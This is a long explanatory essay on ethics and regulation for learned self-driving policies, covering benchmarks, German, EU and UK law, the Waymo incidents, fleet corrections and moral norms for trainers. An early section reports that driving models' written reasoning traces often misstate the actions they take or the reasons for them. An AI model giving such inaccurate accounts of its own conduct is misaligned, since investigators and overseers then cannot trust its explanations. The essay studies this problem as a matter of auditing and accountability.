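A path can lose up to 2 points for jerky or winding driving, unless it leaves the road or crashes. A path that partly resembles one of the better paths earns a partial score.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06. This falls between the scores for ignoring the instruction and for driving at the wrong speed, and the model's median was only 3.5. Its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, averaged 4.69, and two other driving models that reason in words, OneVL and AutoVLA, averaged 3.91 and 3.13. Three models that do not reason in words averaged between 2.74 and 3.52.

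Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The reasoning models did score higher as a group, although one of them, AutoVLA, scored below two of the three models without reasoning. The models also differ in age, size and training data, so this comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the higher scores.

### Stated actions and planned paths

The researchers then checked whether the models' planned paths matched their written traces. They divided each five-second plan into the first three seconds and the last two. For each part, they compared the steering and speed change described in the trace with those in the planned path, making four comparisons per scene. A small language model matched the wording of the trace to a fixed list of actions, such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left".

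All four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner, they matched in 14%. For three general-purpose models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), they matched in 30–39% of scenes when the models reasoned in English and in 21–42% when the models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

This is a strict test. When the stated actions are scored one at a time, 56% of Alpamayo 2's match its path. Some of the mismatches may also be trivial. At high speed, for instance, a path that ends 20 centimetres to one side of a straight line counts as steering slightly. Wagner and colleagues argue that most mismatches are genuine, because the results changed little when they also accepted the second most likely reading of the trace. But for Alpamayo 2, this raised the share of matching actions from 56% to 67%.

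To find out which was better when the trace and the path disagreed, the researchers converted the stated actions into a path, using a simple formula for how a car moves, and scored the result. The average score went up for eight of the ten models. The weakest planner, Molmo2-ER, gained the most, from 2.15 to 3.49. When AutoVLA's trace and path disagreed and their scores differed, the stated action scored higher 86% of the time.

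The two exceptions, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, were the best planners. Their scores fell from 4.69 to 4.30 and from 5.06 to 4.69, and their stated actions won only 46% and 38% of such disagreements. GPT-5.6 Luna's gain of 0.05 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

According to Wagner and colleagues, models usually fail because a bad decoder turns a good plan into a poor path. Their evidence supports this for the weaker models, but the way they tuned their formula may also explain some of the gain. They tuned it on expert driving from the dataset's training scenes, which the models had never seen. A sensible translation of "decelerate slightly" into metres per second squared would improve a clumsy path even if the reasoning behind it was mediocre.

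### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

If a model's reasoning guides its driving, removing that reasoning should make the driving worse. To test this, the researchers hid the reasoning trace from the path-planning part of the two Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating any reasoning.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
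| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |

Three of the four models did slightly better without the reasoning trace, though most of the changes were close to the variation between runs. This weakens the simplest explanation for why reasoning models generalise better. If Alpamayo 2 plans just as well without its trace, its lead over older systems must come from something else, perhaps its size or what it learned in training.

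In a second test, the researchers kept the reasoning traces but turned them into nonsense. A language model picks each word at random, favouring likely ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The researchers raised the temperature of the two Alpamayo models until the traces were a jumble of code fragments and words from several languages. The traces then matched the planned paths much less often, but the quality of the paths fell only moderately. The planning part of these models can also use the camera images directly, and Wagner and colleagues think it largely bypasses the words.

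Seo and Joa's results suggest that the words in the trace matter more than this. They also used Alpamayo 1.5, and built a control for how strongly the trace influences the path. They ran the model through 300 scenes in a closed-loop simulator and counted those it finished without leaving the road or having an at-fault collision.

| Influence of the reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
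|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Normal | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each planning step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning increased collisions from 13 to 21, though Seo and Joa ran each scene only once per setting, so chance may account for some of the difference. When they instead compared the planned paths with recordings, removing the reasoning slightly improved the results, much as Wagner and colleagues had found. The harm may therefore appear only when the car has to keep driving from where its plan has taken it.

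Their work also shows that a reasoning trace can cause a driving error. In one scene, the model wrote that it would change lanes where there was no lane to change into, and its path followed that mistaken plan. Developers therefore have to worry about the car following bad reasoning as well as ignoring good reasoning.

### How far the results extend

KITScenes LongTail only approximates closed-loop driving, because other road users do not react to the planned path. To check the approximation, the paper compares its score with closed-loop results in Bench2Drive and reports a correlation of 0.59, against −0.45 for distance from the expert's path. The paper considers this good, and it is better than distance alone, but the score accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the closed-loop results. The check also used a single driving model, so the relationship might be different for others.

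The dataset provides even less information about dilemmas. Wagner and colleagues list the types of scene but do not report how many are dilemmas, and there are probably very few. An expert's drive through each scene counts as the right answer. The crashes among the reference paths involve the vehicle ahead or fixed objects such as signs and buildings, and every crash scores zero, whoever would be hurt. Waymo's benchmark has a similar gap, because raters had to find at least one acceptable path in each scene. Neither scale has a suitable way to score a scene in which every path would injure somebody.

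These benchmarks can therefore show whether a car finds the safe option in an unusual situation, but not how it distributes harm when no safe option exists. Testers could build such dilemmas in a simulator and record whom the car endangers. Even if they disagreed about the right answer, they could learn, for example, that the car steers towards cyclists more often than towards vans.

### What a sound reason proves

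Suppose that a model in the street scene writes that it will brake gently because a van is close behind, and the car then brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared. Both the reason and the action are sound, but the van may not be why the car braked gently. The model may brake gently whenever traffic is dense, because the drivers it learned from did.

A car that acts for the wrong reasons can hurt someone, whether or not cars ought to act for the right ones. If the child is 20 metres ahead and there is nothing behind, full braking stops the car in time. A car that still brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared hits the child at about 15 km/h, which testers could not have predicted from the trace of the first scene.

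Wagner and colleagues nevertheless consider traces more useful for auditing than people commonly assume, because in most of the models the traces described better actions than those in the planned path. This finding is a good reason to improve the models, but it is less helpful to a crash investigator, who needs to know why the car acted as it did. A sensible plan that the car did not follow does not explain its behaviour, and a company should not present that plan as the reason for it.

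Developers can build the car to carry out whatever action the trace states. Wagner and colleagues favour this kind of design, which would let investigators trust the trace as a record of the action the car attempted. However, it lowered the best planner's average score by 0.37 points, so people on the road might face a higher risk of being hit. The trace could also still misstate the reason for an action. For example, the model could write "slow down" because of the traffic but give the van as its reason.

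Developers can check this more directly by changing the simulated scene. If they remove the van and the car brakes just as gently, the van was not the reason for the gentle braking.

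## Meeting the law and correcting a fleet after a failure

A regulator could run that test too, and may have to. Much of the law on automated driving specifies how a vehicle must behave but not how its software must work. A developer with a hand-written planner can show an inspector the code that carries out a legal duty, while one with a learned policy can show only the training regime, the written constraints around the policy and the car's record in tests.

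### Germany's ethics code

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. A year later the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, which are binding only where parliament later wrote them into law.

Most of the rules on conflicts are written in terms of programming. Rule 7 requires developers to program a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this could go wrong, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could already apply it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. Under Rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental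 constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. The rules therefore did not amount to a full specification, even for an engineer writing every instruction by hand.

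Developers can still test a learned policy against parts of it. For rule 7, they can simulate conflicts in which the car has to hit either a person or a parked vehicle, and count how often it hits the person. They can also read the reward function, if there is one. A reward function like GIGAFLOW's, which penalises hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle equally, does not favour hitting the parked vehicle over hitting the person.

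The ban on personal distinctions is harder to check, because a policy that works from camera images may respond to age even if nobody mentioned age in training. Suppose testers build 1,000 dilemmas in which the car must hit either a young adult on one side or an old person on the other, and run each one twice, swapping the two people for the second run. If the car always makes the same choice in the same scene, and its choice doesn't depend on who stands where, it will hit the old person in exactly 1,000 of the 2,000 runs. If it hits the old person in 1,100, appearance changed its choice in at least 100 of the dilemmas. The cause might be innocent, such as dark clothing that the cameras pick up late. Rule 9 does not specify whether an unintended unequal result counts as a distinction.

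Rule 5 fits a learned policy better. It requires developers to prevent critical situations through defensive, anticipatory driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. Slowing down for the ball before the child appears is driving of this kind, and careful human drivers provide many examples of it.

### Learning and self-learning systems

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving distinguished learning systems, which developers train before release, from self-learning systems, which keep changing while the vehicle is in use. Each self-learning car would gradually learn different things, so developers could infer little about one car from testing another. The commission therefore wanted self-learning kept away from safety-critical functions until developers could show with enough certainty that it judged situations correctly. It thought such a system might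 meanwhile adapt to a driver's personal style.

If a company trains a policy centrally and installs the same weights in every car, the policy is a learning system in this sense, even if the cars send back recordings for the next round of training. But each round produces a new policy, and a company that retrains every few weeks raises much the same problem as a self-learning car, except that somebody can test each version before release.

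Several of the commission's less famous proposals deal with this situation. Manufacturers should keep observing the cars they have delivered and improve them where possible and reasonable. They should report errors to a public catalogue of dangerous scenarios, which an independent body would use to develop common standards and perhaps acceptance tests. Cars should check that they have every critical update and switch off the affected function if one is missing. A shared catalogue would be especially valuable for the long tail, because one company's failure would become a test for all the others before their cars met the same conflict.

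### Section 1e and the approval ordinance

In 2021 parliament turned part of the code into law. *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2026 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, summarises section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which applies to vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must weigh those interests and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers somebody's life, it may not value people differently because of their personal characteristics. Parliament left out the code's ban on offsetting victims against one another, but it did not require cars to save the greater number of people.

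The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating these vehicles, last amended in May 2026. A car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers nobody else. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it may not put their protection below that of its occupants. This rule is incompatible with the promise von Hugo made for Mercedes in 2016.

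The ordinance covers unforeseen conflicts by requiring the vehicle to react "appropriately" to unexpected events, including sudden ones, but it does not define an appropriate reaction. The approving authority, however, disregards unforeseeable circumstances when it decides which streets the vehicle may use. For example, it need not consider whether an underpass might flood, although the vehicle would still have to handle the flood.

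Inspectors can check the numerical requirements without reading any code. When a car gives way, it must stay more than three seconds from a calculated collision with the road user who has priority. If that road user is approaching at 50 km/h, the car may pull out only when they are more than 42 metres away. A simulator can measure this time gap for any policy, and doing so would have exposed the Tartu cars that pulled out of side roads and relied on others to yield. A developer may depart from the three-second requirement, but must document and justify doing so.

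The ordinance also tells developers to assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. With that figure in the RSS formula instead of 7, the required gap at 50 km/h in the earlier example grows from 21.1 metres to 25.3. (The ordinance does not prescribe RSS, and takes the following distance itself from ordinary traffic law.)

The ordinance normally limits the acceleration of a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers to 2.4 metres per second squared. If this includes braking, as the wording suggests, a shuttle bus travelling at 50 km/h would need 40 metres to stop and would hit a child 25 metres ahead. The ordinance allows a vehicle to exceed the limit depending on the danger to passengers and to people outside. A developer who trains the bus therefore has to decide, through the reward or the training examples, how many falls inside the bus are acceptable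 to spare the child.

Developers must also submit a safety concept that identifies the dangerous scenarios in the vehicle's operating area, and show by statistical analysis of recorded driving that the list is complete enough. The ordinance names no method. One possibility is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next conflict is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / conflicts recorded

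If a fleet has recorded 10,000 conflicts and 80 types have occurred only once, about one in every 125 further conflicts will be of a new type. This is one of the few ways to estimate how often a car will meet something that nobody has listed, but the estimate depends on how finely staff divide conflicts into types. A company that files ladders, mattresses and burning tyres under "object in road" will have fewer types seen only once, so its list will look more complete.

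Section 1e requires the vehicle to recognise its system's limits and put itself in a minimal risk condition when it reaches one. This is perhaps the section's hardest duty for a learned policy to meet. Unlike a hand-written planner, which can detect that none of its rules applies, a learned policy produces a steering command for any input. Developers therefore need a separate monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes, and they have to show that it works on scenes they did not think of.

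Once a vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals has stopped in this condition, the ordinance allows it to move again only if a human supervisor initiates the movement. A similar rule could have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash, if the car's first stop had counted as stopping in this condition.

The regulator, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, can also demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. Inspectors cannot read from a learned policy how the car responds to vans, but they could run a copy of the policy in their own simulator, on conflicts the manufacturer has not seen.

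None of this affects whether an injured person receives compensation. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a vehicle's keeper is liable for harm from its operation even if the keeper is not at fault, that a technical defect normally does not remove that liability, and that victims can claim directly from the insurer. A pedestrian does not have to find out whether a rule or a set of weights caused the crash, though the insurer and the manufacturer may have to argue about it.

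### European and United Nations rules

An EU type-approval allows a manufacturer to sell a vehicle throughout the Union. Since 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 has set out how a fully automated driving system can obtain one. Like German law, the regulation prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the vehicle below its occupants. For overall safety, it suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

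In May 2026, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported that such approvals were still available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The European Commission had said in 2022 that the limit would let it gather experience quickly, and that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024.

A fleet of 1,500 cars cannot soon gather enough experience to confirm the safety target. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the target, the cars would have to run for about 30 million hours without killing anyone. If each car drove ten hours a day, this would take five and a half years, during which the developer would probably retrain the policy many times. Approval therefore has to depend largely on simulation, track tests and an audit of how the company manages safety.

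The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries outside Europe also apply. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. For some scenarios, it defines a careful human driver numerically, including a delay of 0.75 seconds before braking. In January 2026 a UNECE working party agreed a much broader draft regulation for automated driving systems and sent it for a vote planned for that June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and to keep monitoring and reporting after release. This approach suits learned policies because the evidence can come from behaviour, but it also gives manufacturers considerable freedom to choose which behaviour to present.

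### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains very little about particular conflicts. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it is an offence to withhold information about safety or give false information about it. In 2025 the government said it intended to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, after pilot services starting in spring 2026.

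This standard applies to conduct, so a developer can in principle meet it without any written instructions. But somebody must decide what a careful and competent driver would have done, and small assumptions can change the answer. In the street scene, with the child 25 metres ahead, a driver who takes a second to react hits the child at about 22 km/h, while one who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes just as hard stops 80 centimetres short. A car that hits the child at 15 km/h would therefore pass if judged against the first driver but fail if judged against the second.

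The comparison also gives no direct guidance on dilemmas, because careful drivers have no agreed practice for choosing between a child and a cyclist. The Act does not contain Germany's ban on distinctions based on personal characteristics, though other British law might forbid a car to prefer one group to another.

### Waymo and the school buses

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need federal approval before they put a driving system on the road. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. States set the traffic rules, and all of them require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing.

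In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the flashing lights and stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, where school buses carry cameras, the school district had counted 19 similar violations by 20 November. The district said that in one of them, a car drove on just after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road.

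Waymo had finished updating its software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall for about 3,000 vehicles, which already had the update. But according to the district, five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo told it about software changes, and more followed in December and January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, began its own inquiry in January 2026. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

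The public evidence does not establish that these violations came from a learned policy failing to generalise. The recall described what the cars did without tracing it to a learned or a written component. Waymo's explanation for Atlanta concerned what the car could see. In one of the January cases in Austin, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A better driving policy would not have corrected that answer, but a rule to wait until the car itself detected that the lights had gone off might have prevented it from passing.

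Still, the case shows that a correction can fail even when the conflict was thoroughly foreseen. School buses are large, yellow and common, and the law on them is clear. If Waymo's first update fixed only the scenes its engineers had examined, it resembled the correction for the van in the linear model, which had the wrong effect in scenes that nobody had included.

### The collision in Santa Monica

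On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. NHTSA said the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked cars were nearby.

According to Waymo, the car braked from about 27 km/h (17 mph) to less than 10 km/h before it hit the child. The company said that, based on a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 22 km/h. It gave this result without publishing the reconstruction behind it.

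The figures are plausible. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between their impact speeds implies that the car began braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. A computer can easily start braking that much sooner than a person. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the modelled driver would have struck the child with about five times as much energy.

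But Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 27 km/h. A careful driver who saw the school, the children and the double-parked cars might have slowed to 19 km/h. Even if this driver began to brake 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car did, they would have stopped just before reaching the child. So even if Waymo's claim about the last second is right, its car may not have driven as well as a careful person. NHTSA opened an investigation into this question, including whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour.

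Roff's point about sequence applies here, because a model that starts when the child appears leaves out the choice of approach speed. Waymo or NHTSA could test that choice by simulating the same policy on the same street, with and without the school, the children and the parked cars, and checking whether its speed changes.

### Finding the conflict type and choosing a correction

After a failure, a developer first has to decide what kind of conflict it was. The Atlanta case could be defined as narrowly as "school bus seen from a driveway" or as broadly as "vehicle with flashing lights". A narrow definition leads to a quick correction with few side effects, but the car may fail again in a slightly different situation. A broad one protects against related failures but also changes more of the car's ordinary driving.

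Fleet recordings can help engineers decide how broadly to define the type of failure. Suppose a search finds 400 encounters with stopped school buses, and the cars handled 385 of them correctly. If 12 of the 15 failures happened when the stop arm was hidden from the car, the type is probably "school bus with its signals partly hidden". The engineers should also check the 385 successes, since in some of them the car may have stopped only because the vehicle in front did, and would have failed on an empty road.

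The next choice is between adding data and adding a rule. For school buses, the case for a rule is strong because the law is exact enough for engineers to code. A driver must stop and stay stopped until the lights go off. But the rule is useless if the car does not detect the lights, so the developer will probably also need more recordings of buses from awkward angles.

Training the whole policy on those recordings may also change how the car responds to fire engines, tow trucks and level crossings, which have flashing lights too. A car that has learned to wait whenever it sees flashing lights could block a fire crew.

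In the Santa Monica case, no law specifies how much a driver should slow for double-parked cars outside a school. A car might learn from recordings of careful drivers to recognise many such situations, including some without a school. A written rule limiting the car to 19 km/h near schools at drop-off time would be cruder but more certain. Driving 300 metres at that speed would take about 17 seconds longer than at 27 km/h. A developer could reasonably add the rule at once and replace it later if the retrained policy proves to slow down on its own.

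### Retesting before release

A correction can make the car worse at something it used to do well, which engineers call a regression. To find regressions, they run the old and new versions through the same stored scenes and compare the results scene by scene. The most useful scenes resemble the situation the correction addresses. After a change for school buses, these are scenes with parked buses with no lights on, ambulances, railway crossings, and buses on the far side of a divided road, where many states do not require drivers to stop.

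Detecting a small regression takes many test scenes. If the old version fails in 1% of related scenes and the new one in 1.5%, testers need about 6,000 separately drawn scenes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of confidence. Running both versions through the same scenes can reduce this number, because most scenes turn out the same way for both. The test set should also include scenes from earlier corrections, since a new correction can undo an old one.

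The team must also decide which regressions it will accept, which is an ethical decision even though it appears in a release checklist. If the team refuses any new failure, it may never release an improvement, because almost any retraining makes some outcomes worse. But if it looks only at the total number of failures, it could accept a version that prevents 90 scraped bumpers and hits two more pedestrians. A compromise is to forbid new failures that would injure someone and allow a limited number of others.

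Simulation may miss a regression, so developers can also run the new version in the background of cars on the road and record where it would have acted differently. This test puts nobody at risk because the old version is still driving, but for the same reason engineers cannot see what would have happened if the new version had acted. They can then release the update to a few cars before the rest of the fleet. A slow release exposes fewer people to a regression, but it leaves more cars driving with the known fault in the meantime.

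### Whether to keep driving

The Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate while pupils were travelling to and from school until it had solved the problem. Waymo declined, citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians.

The company's argument is worth working through with invented figures. Suppose the fleet drives 2 million miles in the two weeks it takes to correct the fault. Human drivers injure 0.8 pedestrians per million miles and the cars injure 0.2. If the company parks every car and people drive all those miles instead, 1.2 more pedestrians are hurt. If the cars keep driving, they pass ten school buses illegally, each time with a 1% chance of injuring a child, which comes to 0.1 injuries. On these figures, parking the whole fleet would do more harm than good.

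The district had asked for much less. If 15% of the miles fall within school travel times, stopping the cars only during those times would cause 0.18 more injuries and prevent 0.1, assuming a 1% chance of injury per violation. At a 2% chance, it would prevent 0.2 and be the better choice. It would also be better at 1% if only half of the cancelled journeys would have been made in human-driven cars. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to settle the matter, and a child stepping off a school bus counts the same in the totals as any other pedestrian. Parents may object that the child relies on a legal protection that the company knows its cars sometimes violate.

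German law would give the company less say. Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt can suspend a vehicle's approval while it investigates. It must withdraw the approval if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb, though read literally, that condition would keep every car off the road. It can also attach conditions to an approval at any time, so it could presumably bar the cars from streets around schools at certain hours.

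The manufacturer also needs the authority's permission before it deploys any change to an approved vehicle. This seems to cover retrained software, so an independent body could catch a regression before the software reaches public roads. But during a four-week review, a fleet that illegally passes five school buses a week would commit 20 more violations unless it stopped driving near schools.

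## Whether norms for programmers also bind those who train

An authority can approve a retrained car without settling whether the people who trained it did anything wrong. Philosophers wrote most of the moral norms in this debate for a programmer who decides what the car will do in a crash described in advance, but nobody makes that decision when the car's policy is learned. If a car swerves into a cyclist to avoid a child 10 metres ahead because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so, critics would ask what entitled her to write it. It is harder to know what to ask, or whom to ask, when the swerve results from training.

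### Three positions

The lapse view is that these norms no longer apply, because nobody chose the outcome. Its best argument is that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. A programmer who accepts the norm "never steer into a bystander" can write it as an instruction, but a trainer cannot write it into the weights and may find no way to train it in without making the car worse at something else. Norms against killing also tend to condemn the choice of a victim, and no engineer chose this cyclist. On the lapse view, the swerve resembles a brake failure, so investigators may ask whether the company took reasonable care, but not whether it was right to sacrifice the cyclist.

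The argument shows that trainers cannot guarantee an outcome, but they may still influence it greatly. The lapse view would also let a company escape a norm by replacing its programmed planner with a learned one. If two cars swerved into cyclists equally often, one because of a written rule and the other because its makers trained it on thousands of swerves, it would be odd to condemn only the makers of the first.

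The carry-over view is that the norms for programmers apply unchanged to those who train. If a programmer may not make a car swerve into a cyclist, a trainer may not release a car that does so. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether its makers planned for the crash or left the general driving software to determine the reaction. Leaving a case out of the training is therefore also a choice. Trainers know that their cars will meet dilemmas, and roughly what kinds of harm will follow. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar claim about all engineering in *Ethics and Autonomous Cars* (2011), where he argued that any design that trades striking one object for striking another requires a value judgement. He later added that there is a powerful case for calling a maker negligent if it ignores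 ethics and its car behaves badly.

Meeting this demand could cause deaths. If the only training that removes the swerve also causes more crashes elsewhere, the carry-over view requires the team to accept those crashes. It also requires an assurance about every conflict, which no test can provide.

Basl and Behrends defend the regime view, which holds that the norms apply to the choice of training regime. The same principle may then require different behaviour. For example, a team that wants to save the most lives may accept a car that sometimes hits the larger group, if its training regime saves more lives overall. This view fits what trainers control, but it is less convincing for norms that protect individuals. A pedestrian whom the car hits on the pavement may object that it should not have been there, and she will not accept the reply that the regime saved somebody else on another street.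 Basl and Behrends discuss a principle about the number of lives saved, and leave open how a norm that protects individuals would apply to a regime.

### Intention, foresight and targeting

The lapse view gets much of its appeal from the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong. The good at stake must also be important enough to justify the harm. The bystander who diverts the trolley foresees that a person on the side track will die, but the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge, however, needs his body to stop the trolley.

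Programmers do not always intend the harm their code causes. A programmer who tells a car to accelerate into Keeling's skidding motorcyclist intends the collision, because hitting him is the means of saving the crowd. But one who tells a car to swerve away from a child may only foresee that it will sometimes hit a cyclist. People who train a car can also intend harm. If a team fills a training set with simulated rammings and marks them as correct, it intends the car to ram people, even though no line of code is written for ramming.

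More often, trainers foresee harm with near certainty but don't intend it. In the earlier comparison of two regimes, a fleet that drove a billion miles under regime A would have about 20 unavoidable crashes and hit the larger group in about 12 of them. If the crashes are independent, the chance that the fleet never hits the larger group is about 1 in 160,000. The team cannot know who the victims will be or where the crashes will happen. It is still misleading to say that nobody chose the outcome for the fleet as a whole, though this is true of each crash. Every carmaker foresees deaths, so foresight alone does not make the team's decision wrong, but it does mean that the team needs a good enough reason for accepting the harm and must have looked for a regime that causes less.

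In other cases, the team neither intended nor foresaw the harm, but would have found it with proper testing. These are cases of negligence, and they may well be the most common kind with learned policies.

Lin's best-known worry is about premeditation. Stanford CIS's *What Autonomous Cars Can Teach Us About Driving* explains that when a human driver swerves and kills someone, people put it down to instinct and panic. A programmer, however, makes the same decision calmly, months ahead. According to Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, Lin wrote in 2014 that a system for choosing what to hit resembles "a targeting algorithm, similar to those for military weapons systems". His example was a car that must hit one of two vehicles and picks the Volvo, or must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one in a helmet, because the people hit are more likely to survive. Lin objects that such a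 car penalises riders for behaving responsibly and might encourage some to stop wearing helmets.

The worry about programming cars to target a class of people partly disappears when the behaviour is learned, because no instruction names a class to hit. But if developers reward a car for reducing expected injury and it endangers helmeted riders as a result, those riders have the same complaint as if it had been programmed to target them. The developers also set the training penalties calmly, months in advance.

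If the tendency arises by accident and nobody has noticed it, "targeting" is too strong a word. That changes once testers find it and the company releases the car anyway, because the company then knows whom its car puts at risk. A company could avoid this knowledge by not testing, so a norm against targeting does little to protect the riders unless companies also have a duty to test for such tendencies.

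### Minimising harm

The norm of minimising harm concerns risk, and it carries over from programming to training better than any of the other norms. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended it in 2017 with an argument that Hübner and White set out in detail. If every owner could choose whether their car protects its occupants above all or minimises harm to everyone, each would do better by choosing protection, whatever other people chose. But if everyone chose protection, everyone would be worse off than if all cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should impose one setting on all cars.

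To find out which setting, they ask what a self-interested person would want without knowing her place in a future crash. If she is equally likely to be any of the *N* people involved, and *h* is the harm to each of them, then

her expected harm = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *N*

This is the average harm, so she should want the setting that makes the average as small as possible.

The same reasoning that was used to defend a crash setting supports the regime view once the behaviour is learned. A person who does not know her place in a crash also does not know whether she will be in one, so her risk of dying depends on how many crashes there are as well as on what the cars do in them. In the earlier example, she should therefore prefer regime A, under which fewer people died overall, even though a car trained under regime B would give her better odds in an unavoidable crash.

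Hübner and White reject the argument because it would also support the "survival lottery" that the philosopher John Harris described in 1975. In Harris's imaginary society, doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random whenever that person's organs can save two or more patients. Everyone is more likely to be saved by this scheme than killed by it, so a self-interested person should vote for it, but most people find it abhorrent. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, had already held that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs the whole supply, but may not kill one patient and share out his organs among five.

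Hübner and White conclude that a car should minimise harm only within limits that protect people who are not involved in the impending crash. A training team needs such limits too, because a training method might reduce total deaths by producing a car that swerves onto the pavement to avoid collisions, and the team could not rule out that method by counting deaths.

### Keeping harm away from bystanders

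Lawlor (2021) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should not swerve to avoid the people in its path if this would put others at risk. In one of his cases, set in Britain, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One woman judges correctly that she has time and runs to the far lane, which is empty. Five friends follow her too late and are in the car's path. The seventh person stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop, so it can hit the five, swerve right into the woman, or swerve left into the person on the pavement.

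If only the number of deaths mattered, both swerves would be equally good and better than braking in lane. Lawlor thinks swerving onto the pavement is clearly worse, because pavements, crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces. More generally, he counts people as being in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. This includes the woman in the far lane, so the car should brake in its lane and hit the five. It also includes the passengers of a car driving lawfully, so the car should not drive off a cliff to spare people who have run in front of it.

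He means this as a limit on what cars may do, not as a goal. A car does not have to make pavements as safe as possible, for instance by ramming another vehicle that is veering towards pedestrians. Nor does the norm forbid hard braking when someone is close behind, because drivers have a duty to leave enough room. In the street scene, Lawlor's argument therefore permits full braking despite the van, though it gives no reason against the gentle braking that spares everyone.

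The norm concerns actions, but Lawlor applies it to risky actions as well. In his hardest case, a lorry appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90% chance of colliding with the lorry, and each passenger would then have a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian on the pavement. On average, 1.8 people die if it stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves. Lawlor still thinks it should stay on course. He argues that a surgeon may not expose a healthy patient to a 1% risk of death without consent, even to save five others.

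Many readers will find this too strict, since staying on course causes 180 times as many deaths. They might reply that the pedestrian could be a passenger tomorrow, and so benefits from a rule that lets cars swerve. But the healthy patient could also need an organ tomorrow, and that does not entitle the surgeon to take the patient's organs. Lawlor would permit the swerve if the risk to the pedestrian were negligible, but does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

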